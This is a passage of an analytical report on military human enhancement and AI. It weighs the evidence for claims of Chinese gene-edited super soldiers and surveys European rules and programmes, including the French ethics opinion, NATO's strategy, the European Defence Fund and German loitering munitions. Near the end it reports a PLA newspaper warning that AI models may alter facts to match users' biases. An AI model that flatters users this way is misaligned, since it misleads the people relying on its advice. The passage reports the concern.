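In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who has no documented link to the military's plans, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells, to protect the children from infection. A third child with edited genes was born later. A Chinese court found that he and two others had broken the rules on biomedical research and ethics, and it fined and imprisoned him. The case also involved forged ethical review papers and doctors who did not know that they were implanting edited embryos, according to The Debrief's *China May Have Conducted Human Testing to Create Biologically Enhanced Soldiers*.

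Some scientists speculated that losing CCR5 might also improve the twins' thinking. This speculation helped connect a case about HIV with the idea of enhancement, but nobody has shown that the twins benefited in this way. In 2019 Kania and VornDick thought it was unclear whether the government had approved or funded He Jiankui's work.

In their articles that year, Kania and VornDick also noted that PLA medical institutions were involved in five of the 14 known Chinese trials of CRISPR in patients. They called this striking, and it does show that PLA doctors know how to use the tool. But most of the trials were for cancer. In the example Kania and VornDick cite, doctors remove PD-1, a gene that restrains immune cells, so that the cells will attack tumours more strongly. That may help a dying patient, but it would not improve a healthy soldier's physical performance.

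Kania and VornDick also pointed to joint publications by the National University of Defense Technology and BGI, a Chinese company that is one of the world's largest DNA sequencers. They said this work included "the design of tools" for CRISPR. According to its title, the paper they cite is a review of such tools, which help scientists choose where to cut DNA. The publications document the collaboration, but a published review is weak evidence of a weapons project.

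They wrote that using CRISPR to enhance troops "remains only a hypothetical possibility at the present", though there were signs that military researchers were "starting to explore its potential". Other people who used their work often left out the first half of that sentence.

### What John Ratcliffe said

On 3 December 2020 John Ratcliffe, the US director of national intelligence, wrote in a Wall Street Journal opinion article that American intelligence showed China had "conducted human testing" on members of the PLA "in hope of developing soldiers with biologically enhanced capabilities". Snopes' *Is China Genetically Engineering ‘Super Soldiers’?* (2021) reproduces the passage, which does not mention genes.

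Ratcliffe had less than two months left in the job. *Outgoing US Intel Chief Warns China Seeking Global Domination* (Seldin, 2020) reports that some Democrats had accused him of promoting a "false narrative" by insisting that China was a greater threat than Russia. That gave him a political reason to make the case against China forcefully, but it does not show that the intelligence was wrong.

Ratcliffe did not say what the PLA had tested, on how many people, whether they had agreed to it or whether it had worked. Read literally, his sentence could describe something as unremarkable as a trial of modafinil on tired Chinese pilots. The US Navy's trial of caffeine on exhausted SEAL trainees would also count as human testing in hope of biological enhancement.

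According to the Center for Genetics and Society, NBC speculated that the tests might involve CRISPR and cited the 2019 article by Kania and VornDick. Futurism reported that neither Ratcliffe nor the CIA answered NBC's request for more information.

Within days, Ratcliffe himself discussed gene editing in two interviews. On Fox News, he said that China wanted to make its two million troops stronger "through gene editing", as quoted in Legal Insurrection's *DNI Ratcliffe* (2020). He told Tucker Carlson that the Chinese were doing "what you referenced, which is called gene editing", and were experimenting on DNA to make their troops more powerful (Washington Examiner, 2020).

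The words "what you referenced" show that Carlson had brought up gene editing first. Ratcliffe may have been confirming something he knew from secret reports, or agreeing with a claim that journalists had taken from an article, where it was only a hypothesis. Because outsiders cannot tell which, there is reason not to treat the interview as separate confirmation of the article.

Hua Chunying, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, accused Ratcliffe of repeating "lies and rumours" and called his article "yet another hodgepodge of lies", according to Hong Kong Free Press' *China slams US national security allegations as hodgepodge of lies* (2020). Her reported answer responded to his whole attack on China and did not address the tests on soldiers. The Chinese government publishes little about its military, so its blanket denial is not much evidence either way.

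Retellings soon became more definite. BioSpace's *Is CRISPR in use to Create China Super Soldiers?* said Ratcliffe's article was about genetic engineering. It also quoted Kania and VornDick's description of the 2016 dissertation but added the words "i.e. developing China super soldiers" inside the quotation marks. About two months after Ratcliffe's article, The Daily Wire's *Human Experimentation And Gene-Editing* said he had revealed that China "is developing biologically enhanced soldiers", although he had described this as a hope.

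Snopes investigated the claim in March 2021, after a popular video had spread it further, and found no evidence that China was genetically enhancing its soldiers. Snopes asked the intelligence director's office whether the new Biden administration stood by Ratcliffe's statement, but had received no answer by the time it published.

### The "brain-control weaponry" of 2021

In December 2021, the Biden administration's Commerce Department added AMMS and eleven of its institutes to the Entity List, which means American companies need a licence to export certain goods to them. The department's notice accused AMMS and the institutes of using biotechnology for Chinese military purposes, including "purported brain-control weaponry".

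This was an official act with practical consequences, so it is stronger evidence of American concern than a newspaper article. But the notice did not include the intelligence behind it, and the word "purported" leaves open whether any such weapon existed or worked. The department could have meant a drone that a soldier steers by thought, which would fit the known research at AMMS, or a device that disrupts an enemy's mind, which He Fuchu had predicted. Neither meaning supports the claim about edited genes.

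### The biotechnology commission and Senator Warner

The claim reappeared in April 2025 in *Charting the Future of Biotechnology*, the final report of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), whose 12 members included four from Congress. The report says adversaries "could engineer" super soldiers with greater intelligence and endurance, in a list of dangers that might follow "if the United States fails to act". Elsewhere, it says drone warfare would seem quaint "if we are faced with genetically enhanced PLA super-soldiers".

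Both sentences are conditional. The commissioners made a firmer claim when they wrote that the Chinese Communist Party "aims to use biotechnology-powered troops", which they said it calls "intelligent warfare". That misdescribes the Chinese concept of intelligentized warfare, which is mainly about AI, with enhanced people at most one part of it.

Senator Todd Young, the commission's chair, went further than its report on the day it was released. Young (2025) told a House armed services panel that the possibility of Chinese super soldiers was "no longer science fiction", whereas the report had conceded that they "may sound like science fiction today". Young also said that other scientists had "surely followed" He Jiankui, but didn't name any. Another commissioner, Dov Zakheim, called super soldiers "a clear Chinese objective" in The Hill.

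Axios' *U.S. trails China in race to utilize biotech on the battlefield* also removed the condition. It says drone warfare will seem quaint "the day" the PLA debuts its enhanced troops, where the commission had written "if".

In May 2025 Senator Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Newsmax (2025) without qualification that the Chinese were "literally combining the powers of AI with bioengineering and creating super soldiers". Warner sees classified reports, so his statement deserves some weight as an official claim. But he gave no example, and he was speaking loosely on television while arguing against cuts to American research.

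Some claims remained cautious. In September 2025 a proposed amendment on the website of the House Rules Committee (2025) described China's fusion of civilian and military research as "potentially enabling" enhanced soldiers, which is about as much as the public evidence supports. Hudson Institute's *Why the US Needs to Win the Biotechnology Race against the CCP* (2025), an announcement for an event with the head of an American biotechnology company, cited "strong evidence" that China was studying genetic enhancement for military purposes. That claim is only about research, so the 2016 dissertation would be enough to support it.

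In December 2025, Warner called the prospect of enhanced Chinese soldiers "terrifying" at a CNBC conference. Newsio's *‘Terrifying’: Why U.S. senator in top intel post wants more spying* (2025) reported his remarks and cited Ratcliffe's article from five years earlier to support the fear. Ratcliffe was by then director of the CIA.

Warner's main subject that day was BGI, which he expects to become a bigger problem than the telecoms company Huawei because it is "hoovering up DNA data". A large collection of DNA can help scientists link genes to traits, and BGI once asked very intelligent people for samples to study intelligence. BGI says it follows the law and has no access to Americans' personal data in any of its work. Even with that access, finding the genes would be only the first step, and probably the easier one.

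### Why editing a soldier is hard

Strength, endurance and intelligence depend on very large numbers of genetic differences, most of which have a tiny effect. A simple model shows what this means for an editor. Suppose that *n* places in the genome affect a trait equally. At each place a person carries zero, one or two copies of the helpful version, and each copy raises the trait by *a* standard deviations. If the helpful and unhelpful versions are equally common, the number of copies at one place has a variance of ½, so all the places together contribute a variance of:

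n · a² / 2

Suppose also that these genes explain half of the variation between people. The total variance is 1 when the trait is measured in standard deviations, so the expression above must equal ½, which gives:

a = 1 / √n

To raise a person by one standard deviation, or 15 points on an IQ test, an editor would have to add 1/a copies, which equals √n. That is about 32 successful edits for 1,000 places and about 110 for 12,000, which is roughly the number of variants geneticists have linked to height.

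Every edit has to work in the same cell. If each one succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, only about 3% of cells would receive all 32, and about one in 100,000 would receive all 110. The model is also optimistic in assuming that scientists know which genetic differences cause the effect, because many of the known ones are only markers that tend to be inherited along with the real cause.

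An embryo starts as one cell, so an early edit can pass to the whole body, but an adult's brain already has tens of billions of nerve cells. The genes that shaped it also did much of their work before birth and in childhood, so changing them later would not rebuild the brain.

A few genes have large effects on their own. Chinese scientists have bred unusually muscular dogs by editing one gene, and armies might find such genes more tempting than the thousands that influence intelligence. But most genes have several functions. "It's wrong to think that one gene will have one effect," Christophe Galichet of the Francis Crick Institute in London told the BBC, as quoted by Snopes. He gave the example of a person who gains bigger muscles or copes better at high altitude, and later develops cancer.

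Researchers in Shanghai, trying to create a model of disease, used CRISPR in macaques to disable BMAL1, a gene that helps run the body clock. The animals slept less, as DARPA had once wanted soldiers to do, but they also showed signs of psychiatric disorder. In another Chinese study, monkeys that carried the human version of a gene linked to brain development did better on tests of short-term memory, and their brains took longer to develop. This is closer to enhancement, but the scientists had added the gene to embryos, so the study provides little evidence of what could be done for an adult.

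CRISPR can also damage DNA. In 2018 geneticists at the Wellcome Sanger Institute in England found that it sometimes deleted thousands of letters of genetic code, including some far from the intended cut. Such deletions can switch off genes that a cell needs or switch on genes that cause cancer, and standard tests may miss them. VornDick told NBC that he was less concerned about Chinese super soldiers than about the unforeseen consequences of trying to make them.

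Doctors can edit some adult cells safely enough to treat serious illness. In 2023 American regulators approved the first CRISPR treatment for sickle cell disease. Doctors take blood-forming cells out of the patient, edit them and put them back, after strong chemotherapy to make room for them. A military doctor could in theory use the same method to give a soldier more red blood cells and so more endurance. But athletes who cheat already get that result by injecting a hormone, and its effect is temporary.

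Embryo editing avoids some of these problems but creates a long delay. Scientists only worked out how to edit genes with CRISPR in 2012, so anyone edited with it as an embryo could be no older than about 13 at the end of 2026. He Jiankui's twins will turn 18 in 2036. If the PLA has edited any soldiers with CRISPR so far, it must have done so after they were born, by the method least likely to work.

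### Four premises

The claim that China has gene-edited super soldiers combines four premises, and the evidence gets weaker at each step.

| Premise | Best public evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The PLA is interested in enhancing soldiers, including by gene editing | Textbooks, funded projects and the 2016 dissertation | Documented |
| China is able to enhance a healthy adult by gene editing | Skill in treating disease and in editing animals and embryos | Inference, and a weak one |
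| The PLA has tested enhancement on soldiers | Ratcliffe's article and interviews | Official claim |
| The PLA has gene-edited super soldiers in service | Retellings of the other three | Rumour |

A government can be interested in an ability it never achieves, as the American government was in psychic spying for two decades. The third premise does not depend on the second either, because an army can test something that fails, as DARPA did when it paid for a trial of the drug CX717 on tired volunteers.

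The third premise is quite likely true if it covers drugs and brain stimulation, because the PLA funds research on enhancement and such research eventually needs human subjects. The premise is much less certain for gene editing, because Ratcliffe's written statement did not mention it and his spoken statement may have relied on press reports. None of the officials quoted above explicitly said that edited soldiers were already in service, although a viewer who heard Warner say "creating super soldiers" could easily have thought so.

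Secret evidence might change these grades. The commission reviewed classified and public sources and still wrote "could", perhaps because it found nothing firmer or because it was not free to publish what it found.

### Early warning or threat inflation

The commissioners argue that China has treated biotechnology as a strategic priority for 20 years and that the United States has about three years to respond before it risks falling behind for good. Their case for acting early does not depend on super soldiers. In 2010 American researchers wrote 45% of the world's most-cited papers on synthetic biology and Chinese researchers wrote 13%. By 2023 the American share had fallen to 7% and the Chinese share had risen to 60%. A survey of American drug companies found that 79% relied on Chinese contractors for some of their manufacturing.

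They compare the present to the years before the First World War, when the United States had invented the aeroplane but fell behind in using it for war. On this view, a country that waits for proof of a new weapon may get that proof too late. They want Congress to spend at least $15 billion over five years, and their proposals include factories, shared databases, simpler regulation and ethical principles for military use. The Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025) counts 49 recommendations in six areas, and only one of those areas is mainly about defence.

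This argument is reasonable for medicines and supply chains, where the evidence is public, but less convincing for soldiers. Aeroplanes were already flying when armies had to decide whether to buy them, whereas the commissioners concede that biology is "not yet fully engineerable". The prospect of super soldiers makes the danger more vivid but adds little to the case for building a new drug factory.

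Klarenberg, in *The Pentagon Is Using a Fabricated Chinese Threat*, accuses the commission of inflating the danger to justify an American programme. He points out that it often relies on the word "could" and that several commissioners have ties to the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies. Michelle Rozo, the vice chair, works for In-Q-Tel, an investment firm set up by the CIA. He also questions the commission's statement that the Communist Party has long called for "population improvement". He says the commission's evidence includes a 2003 remark about the health of baby girls by a member of a purely advisory body.

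Klarenberg is right that the public evidence is thin. His comparison with the 1950s brainwashing scare is fair up to a point, since the CIA also used a rival's supposed programme to justify its own. But he too overstates his case. A claim without published evidence is not necessarily a fabrication. He describes the commission's focus as overwhelmingly military, but its recommendations do not support this. He also suggests that Ratcliffe may have taken the idea from a fictional scenario written for NATO, but his only support for this is the timing. His article appeared in MintPress News, a partisan outlet, and the experts he cites as critics are mostly fellow opponents of American foreign policy.

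In June 2026 the commission published a follow-up arguing that China was adopting the strategy the commission had recommended to Washington. NSCEB (2026) lists five areas in which Beijing was acting (national strategy, regulation, infrastructure, investment and data), but soldier enhancement is not among them. The commissioners saw China's actions as a reason for Congress to move quickly.

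## 2017 to 2026: Europe's rules and programmes for enhanced soldiers and military AI

European officials share the American worry about falling behind in human enhancement, but so far they have mostly produced rules and studies. No European army is publicly known to have given a healthy soldier an implant. Europe has gone further with AI-guided weapons. In November 2026 Germany finished live-warhead tests of two attack drones made by German start-ups, though it had not yet placed firm orders for regular service.

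National governments make most of the decisions about enhanced soldiers and military AI, because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. Each government chooses which drugs its soldiers may take, which weapons it buys and how its forces use them. The EU funds joint research and development, with conditions, and since 2025 has offered governments up to €150 billion in loans to buy arms. NATO's members can agree on common principles, but the alliance cannot force a national army to follow them.

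### The French opinion on augmented soldiers

In January 2020 the French armed forces ministry asked its new Defence Ethics Committee for advice on "augmented soldiers". The committee's *Opinion on the Augmented Soldier* (2020) became public that December. It looks only ten years ahead because the committee thought a longer forecast would soon be out of date.

The committee counts something as augmentation only if it crosses the "body barrier". Malaria tablets, vaccines and brain implants therefore count, but headsets and training do not, nor does a powered exoskeleton unless the wearer needs surgery to control it. This definition is narrower than the Harvard definition of enhancement in some ways and wider in others. It suits a committee concerned with medical risk, but it leaves out equipment that could affect a soldier's judgement from outside the skull. The committee recognised that problem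 and left it for later work.

Within those limits, the committee would permit a great deal. It wanted research to be "very open as a matter of principle", under the usual rules of medical ethics. Before using an augmentation such as eye surgery, commanders would have to show that it was better than alternatives such as night-vision binoculars. Military doctors would test it and monitor the soldiers afterwards, and designers would make the effects reversible wherever they could. Commanders could not use augmentation as an excuse to cut training or, except in unusual circumstances, to demand longer duty.

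French civilians must normally consent to medical interventions, and the committee kept this as the general rule for soldiers. But it would let commanders override a refusal in justified cases, because soldiers have a duty to obey and a mixed group of augmented and ordinary soldiers might not work well together. French forces already require vaccines and malaria treatment. Drugs that alter alertness still need each soldier's consent, and the committee saw little reason to change that. It noted that 37% of the air force pilots in France's 2011 campaign in Libya had not taken slow-release caffeine, although they flew at night.

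Commanders who override a refusal would still have to explain the risks to the soldier and keep a record. That would rule out the secret dosing of MKULTRA and the vague consent forms at Edgewood, but not compulsory dosing. The committee also worried about pressure from comrades, yet it recommended that soldiers with the same job in the same unit generally receive the same augmentation, which would make anyone who refused stand out more.

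The committee would forbid genetic modification of soldiers in all circumstances. It would also forbid anything that takes away a soldier's free will in deciding to fire, weakens discipline or makes force harder to control. A drug that removed fear, compassion and doubt could turn a soldier into "a mere technician of death". The army could not use an augmentation that stopped a soldier returning to civilian life, such as an artificial arm that was also a weapon and could not be removed. Commanders could not use any augmentation before researchers had studied its side effects, even in an extreme emergency.

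Under the law of war, the committee would treat a weapon built into a prosthesis as a means of warfare and a brain implant that controls an armed drone as a method of warfare, so both could need a legal review. An enemy might also hack such an implant, as researchers had shown was possible with pacemakers and insulin pumps.

### The fear of falling behind

The committee began its case for research with the government's 2017 strategic review, which described more serious conflicts, the spread of advanced weapons and a risk that European powers would be left behind. France also needed enough troops to operate over large areas, and augmentation might let it do more with the forces it had. The committee concluded that research "must not be inhibited".

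The opinion named no rival programme ahead of France's. It did mention the danger of "dropping in status compared to our allies", so the competitors may have included the United States and Britain. That danger is a reasonable argument for keeping researchers informed, but much weaker support for augmenting anyone, since the opinion contains no estimate of what an augmented soldier would add in battle.

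The committee only advises the minister, but news reports made its opinion sound like a decision to go ahead. CNN's *French army gets ethical go-ahead for bionic soldiers* (2020) reported that the armed forces "now have permission" to develop augmented soldiers. IFLScience quoted Florence Parly, the minister at the time, as saying that France was not developing "invasive augmentations", though she did not rule out doing so later. She presumably meant implants and similar devices, because under the committee's definition a stimulant pill would also count.

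An appendix to the opinion lists 16 possible augmentations and records whether each was available to the French armed forces. The seven available ones were all vaccines, malaria drugs or substances to swallow, such as ones that reduce fatigue, stress or pain. None of the six kinds of implant on the list was available, including those for controlling weapons or stimulating the brain. The list documents availability in 2020 and does not show what France has tested since.

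### The British-German paper

Britain and Germany were more enthusiastic. In 2021 the British defence ministry's think-tank and the planning office of the Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces, published *Human Augmentation*, subtitled "The Dawn of a New Paradigm". The paper treats the person as a platform to be understood and upgraded, like a ship or an aircraft. Drone Wars, a group critical of armed drones, quotes its description of people as the "weakest link" in modern warfare in a summary, *MoD report urges embrace of human augmentation* (2021). DARPA had used the same phrase in 2002. The British and German planners came to this view because they expected autonomous systems to outpace the people in charge of them.

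They also suggested that national interest, more than ethics, might in the end decide whether countries adopt augmentation. The French committee, by contrast, refused to accept any justification for genetic changes. A British government blog from Strategic Command (2021), the military organisation that includes the think-tank, compared augmentation to cyber warfare and warned that it "could be even more dangerous if we get left behind". The comparison is not very persuasive, because states were already attacking each other's computers in 2021, whereas nobody had shown that augmented troops would give an army a similar advantage.

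The paper was a conceptual study, which the British government said was meant to lay a foundation for more detailed research. Progress since then has been slow. *Military Human Augmentation*, published in July 2025 by the British military website Wavell Room, called the technology "still some way off". Researchers had measured the benefits of exoskeletons through indicators such as muscle activity and perceived effort, but had not convincingly shown that these gains would help in military tasks. Exoskeletons also needed too much power, the problem that had troubled the American TALOS suit.

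### NATO's strategy

NATO (2024) describes its strategy on biotechnology and human enhancement as the first international strategy of its kind. Defence ministers adopted it in February 2024, and the alliance released a public version in April. The strategy binds together most of the European armies in this comparison, at least politically, though it is not purely European because the United States is also a member of NATO.

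In the public text, NATO defines human enhancement as anything that lets people "operate beyond normal human limits or abilities". Its examples are modest, such as exoskeletons for heavy work and ways to counter fatigue. Members commit to six principles: lawfulness, responsibility, safety, human agency, informed consent and sustainability.

NATO's rule on consent is stricter than France's. Its members promised to use human enhancement only with "explicit and informed consent", with no exception for commanders who think a mission requires it. As a NATO member, France accepted this principle less than four years after its own committee had recommended exceptions. The two texts may conflict less in practice, because the French committee's examples of compulsory treatment were vaccines and malaria drugs, which NATO might class as ordinary medicine. They would still conflict over a compulsory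 stimulant.

NATO is more permissive on genetics. Its members agreed to consider whether an enhancement is invasive, reversible or heritable, but these are not "clear-cut dividing lines". Read literally, the strategy does not rule out even a genetic change that a soldier could pass on to children. French policy advice and the laws of many European countries would forbid such a change. The strategy probably leaves the matter open because 31 governments had to agree on the wording, and it shows no sign of a plan to edit anyone's genes.

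NATO also states that rivals "systematically invest" in these technologies and that Russia invests heavily, but it published no evidence for either claim. The meaning of human enhancement in defence also remained unsettled. In October 2025, the NATO Biotech Conference's *Human Enhancement Applications in Defence and Security* (2025) asked session participants to work out a definition together.

### The European Defence Fund

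The European Defence Fund pays for cross-border military research and development. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/697* (2021), as amended, sets its budget at €9.453 billion for 2021 to 2027, with a third for research and the rest for development. Between 4% and 8% of the budget must support "disruptive" technologies, meaning those that could radically change how armies fight.

The Fund cannot buy weapons for an army. Most applicants must form a group of at least three organisations from three countries. The Fund can cover all research costs, but normally only 20% of the cost of a prototype, or up to 55% with bonuses. At least two governments must also intend to buy the product or use the technology. National governments therefore decide which prototypes go ahead, even when the idea and some of the money come from the EU.

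Most European "soldier systems" are ordinary equipment. One example is ACHILE, a project from the Fund's first round of calls, led by the French company Safran. Its members are developing sensors, communications, protection and power supplies for foot soldiers, with a common design so that parts from different countries fit together. These are external enhancements at most, and the French ethics committee would not count them as augmentation.

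The Fund's AI projects mainly concern software that helps people understand and plan. AI4DEF, led by the Danish company Terma, was meant to give commanders a clearer picture of a situation and suggest options. KOIOS and FaRADAI studied AI that can learn from small amounts of data, which matters to armies because they may have only a few pictures of an enemy's newest vehicle. Before the Fund began, another EU programme put €100 million into the Eurodrone, a large aircraft that a crew flies from the ground.

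The European Defence Fund received 612 proposals for its 2026 calls, 49% more than the year before, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Defence Fund sees record project proposals under 2026 funding calls* (2026). The calls offered about €1 billion. Ukrainian organisations could apply for the first time, which gives European companies a chance to work with people who have used drones in a large war.

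### The ban on funding some autonomous weapons

Article 10(6) of the Fund's regulation bars EU money for developing lethal autonomous weapons that do not offer "the possibility for meaningful human control" over how they choose and attack targets in strikes "against humans". The Fund may still support "early warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes".

Each of these phrases narrows the ban. A weapon with an optional mode in which a person approves every strike might qualify for funding, because human control would be possible even if a commander later switched that mode off. The words "against humans" seem to exempt a weapon that attacks only drones. It is less clear whether they cover an attack on a crewed tank. The regulation does not define meaningful human control, so the experts who screen proposals have to interpret the term.

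The history of the article suggests that some of the narrowing was deliberate. Turek (2024), in *The European Defence Fund*, explains that the European Commission's original proposal mentioned the issue only in its introductory text. The European Parliament then added a ban on funding weapons without meaningful human control over "selecting and attacking individual targets". The final version, which all 27 member governments supported, limited the ban to strikes against humans and added exceptions for defence.

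Turek, a lawyer at the Parliament writing in a personal capacity for the disarmament group Article 36, thinks this vote should influence the international talks on autonomous weapons. Some governments that had opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" in those talks accepted it in EU law. The point about the wording is fair, but a government gives up much less by accepting a condition on a grant than by accepting an international limit on its weapons. Turek acknowledges that the ban applies only to the EU budget. Under this rule, France or Germany could still develop an excluded weapon with its own money.

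Projects that the ban allows also go through an ethics check. Applicants first assess their own proposals, then the Commission screens them with independent experts. For weapons with AI, applicants must explain which functions are autonomous and whether the software could make the weapon indiscriminate. The Commission must reject any proposal it considers ethically unacceptable. This is more scrutiny than many national programmes face in public, but it happens before the money is awarded and cannot control how an army uses the product.

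### What the AI Act leaves to national law

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, excludes AI systems that companies sell or governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies whether a ministry or a private company does the work. Lawmakers reasoned that member states are responsible for national security and that international law is a better framework for AI in the use of lethal force.

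The military exemption covers AI used exclusively for military purposes, so if police later use an army's image-recognition software to find suspects, the Act applies to that use. A company that sells the same product to soldiers and civilians must follow the Act for the civilian version. But an army can use AI in ways that would be illegal for most other employers. For example, the Act bans software that infers workers' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. That ban would not cover a purely military system that monitored soldiers for signs of fear.

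The law of armed conflict, including the duty to review new weapons, still applies to military AI, as do each country's own rules, which differ in detail. The French ethics committee advised in 2021 against fully autonomous lethal weapons, but accepted weapons with some autonomous functions if commanders set the limits. NATO's principles for AI are similar to its principles for enhancement. In its revised AI strategy, NATO also called it vital to use new AI technologies "as soon as possible", where applicable. None of these policies gives outsiders the right to inspect a weapon's software.

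### Germany's attack drones

The clearest European purchases are loitering munitions, drones that circle an area until they find a target, then crash into it and explode. In February 2026 Germany signed contracts for two models, Virtus from the company STARK and HX-2 from Helsing. Virtus can fly for up to 75 minutes and 130 kilometres and has already been used in Ukraine, according to ntv's *Bundeswehr erhält bald Virtus-Kamikazedrohnen* (2026).

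CPM Defence Network's *VIRTUS und HX-2 schließen Hot-Strike-Kampagne erfolgreich ab* (2026), written by the German procurement office's press staff, reports that the VIRTUS and HX-2 drones passed their tests with live warheads. The tests, at a range in Meppen, checked whether the drones hit their targets and whether the warheads worked. The procurement office chose to overlap development, testing and preparation for service, with clauses that let it end the contracts or update the technology. The US Army also tried to move quickly with its IVAS headset, but began production with too little evidence. German lawmakers have guarded against that by allowing purchases for regular service only after a system passes all its qualification tests.

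So far, Germany's firm orders cover only drones for those tests, according to Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026). STARK has spoken of much larger sums, with a first batch worth €275 million and a framework worth €2.9 billion. But Großwald's *STARK Says the First Virtus Deliveries Go to the German Brigade* (2026) found that parliament had approved €270 million in February, and found no record of the framework in parliamentary documents. The €2.9 billion is therefore a company's claim about what Germany might buy and should not be counted as spending.

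The procurement office says these drones attack after an operator has decided. That would make them semi-autonomous under the American definition, if the operator picks the specific target. Helsing advertises that HX-2 can find its target again and attack it after losing its data link. In that case the operator may have decided several minutes earlier, with no way to cancel the attack. Germany has not published enough about the software or its test results for outsiders to judge how often a drone would hit the wrong vehicle.

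Germany plans to equip its new armoured brigade in Lithuania first, from 2027. A third model, the FV-014 from Rheinmetall, an older and much larger German arms company, has yet to undergo its tests. Other countries are also buying these weapons. On 4 December 2026, hartpunkt's *Dänische Aufklärungstruppe führt Loitering-Munition-System Virtus ein* (2026) reported that soldiers from a Danish reconnaissance regiment had become the country's first trained Virtus operators.

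Britain and France have put more emphasis on the software behind the weapons. In its 2025 defence review, Britain promised more than £1 billion for a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors, commanders and weapons. France set up a defence AI agency in 2024 so its ministry could build some systems itself. Both governments want to shorten the time between seeing a target and striking it. NATO bought the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir in 2025 for the same purpose.

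### Joint European plans

The EU is trying to get its members to develop more weapons together. In September 2026 the Council, where national governments meet, approved five joint projects, including one on drones and another on defending the eastern border. The Brussels Times' *EU member states unite on drones, missile defence, and seabed security* (2026) quotes the Irish defence minister, Helen McEntee, promising to work closely with Norway and Ukraine.

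Most of the money would have to come from national budgets. The EU has set aside €325 million for the five projects, whose planned costs run as high as €80 billion each, according to Großwald's *Council Identifies the First Five European Defence Projects of Common Interest* (2026). The whole EU contribution would cover only about 0.4% of the cost of an €80 billion project. The plans show political support for the projects but don't yet show that any weapons have been produced.

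Smaller programmes help young companies to grow. EUbusiness' *EU launches EUR 100m defence scale up call* (2026) describes a €100 million call that opened in June, as the EU extended its research and innovation funding to defence. This brings civilian and military research closer together, a practice American officials criticise in China. The EU's efforts are easier to follow than China's because the EU publishes its calls and their rules.

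### Why the spending figures do not match

Public figures do not allow a like-for-like comparison of European, American and Chinese spending on military AI. China publishes a total defence budget but no breakdown for AI. The United States publishes many budget lines, some of which combine AI with drones or ordinary computing, and keeps others secret. European spending is split among more than two dozen national budgets and the EU's funds. Ministries may also classify spending differently, with one counting a drone's guidance software as AI and another counting the whole drone as ammunition.

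Total military spending is easier to compare, though not very informative. For 2024, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put American spending at $997 billion and estimated China's at $314 billion, while the European Defence Agency put the 27 EU members' spending at €343 billion. The EU countries therefore spent somewhat more than China at market exchange rates. But China's spending buys more because wages are lower and many goods are cheaper there, and 27 armies with separate headquarters and equipment get less for their money than a single army would.

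The European Defence Fund has an average budget of €1.35 billion a year, of which €450 million is for research, while DARPA alone has a budget of about $4 billion. The comparison is rough because neither figure covers only AI, and the European one omits national governments' own research spending. Spending on human enhancement is even harder to compare, because neither the Fund nor the Chinese military publishes a total for it.

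### Competitor or rule-maker

On human enhancement, Europe has mainly written rules. France and NATO have published more detailed principles than the Chinese military has, but there is no public evidence that European troops have abilities beyond those of their American counterparts. The only items on the French committee's list that French forces had in 2020 were vaccines, medicines and other ingested substances. European governments may have secret programmes, and their published fear of falling behind gives them a motive, but that fear is not evidence that such programmes exist.

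The description fits AI-guided weapons much less well. Helsing and STARK design their own drones, and Denmark's training on Virtus suggests that German companies can find customers abroad. The use of Virtus in Ukraine also gives its makers experience with a drone in combat. Europe still depends on American suppliers for some important software, as NATO's purchase of Maven shows, and Germany's firm orders are small. But Europe is a competitor in this field regardless of the EU's rules.

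Germany's purchases of loitering munitions make most sense as preparation for a war with Russia. Germany is sending the first of them to Lithuania, which borders Russian territory, and has drawn on experience from Ukraine to choose and improve them. It would probably buy them even if China stopped developing military AI.

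## 2017 to 2026: how China's military is buying and testing AI

The PLA is trying out AI in almost every part of war, from reading sonar to faking videos, as thousands of its purchase notices show. Most of the notices describe small, quick experiments, and they don't show which ones worked. Outsiders know about the more dramatic machines, such as armed robot dogs and humanoid robots, mainly from displays and state media. There is no public evidence that any regular unit has an armed humanoid.

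### Why the PLA wants AI

Chinese planners describe modernising their forces in three overlapping stages: first machines, then networks and data, then AI. According to *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), Xi Jinping used a speech to the Communist Party's congress in 2017 to tell the PLA to speed up the third stage. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, called that stage a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors. But the PLA has published no official guidance on how it would fight an AI-enabled, or "intelligentized", war, and Bresnick thinks the vagueness is deliberate.

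The PLA is interested in AI partly because of how it plans to win wars. Its planners hope to paralyse an enemy by striking the sensors, communications and command posts that its forces need to fight together. They must search large amounts of data from satellites, drones and radar to find the weak points quickly, and they expect AI to help.

The PLA also doesn't trust its own officers to make good decisions. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) suggests that this makes software that recommends decisions especially attractive to the PLA. Relying on such software is risky, because an officer who can't make a sound plan may not recognise a bad recommendation. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the PLA's newspaper warned of a related "severe threat", that AI models will alter the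 facts to match a user's biases. Software that does this would reinforce an officer's mistakes instead of preventing them.

The same newspaper has promised for years that AI will not replace commanders. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, doubts that the promise can be kept. In July 2026 Xi told the party's leadership that the PLA should "gradually build an intelligent military system" (Varma, 2026, *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*). A month later, in a journal article, the major general who heads a PLA engineering university proposed using AI to automate decisions in real time. Other military scholars, writing in the same journal, wanted algorithms to help commanders develop their own plans. InternetUA's *Китайські військові теоретики окреслили роль ШІ у війнах майбутнього* (2026) summarises both articles from a Bloomberg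 report. Chinese officers evidently haven't settled how much to delegate to AI.

### More than 9,000 purchase requests

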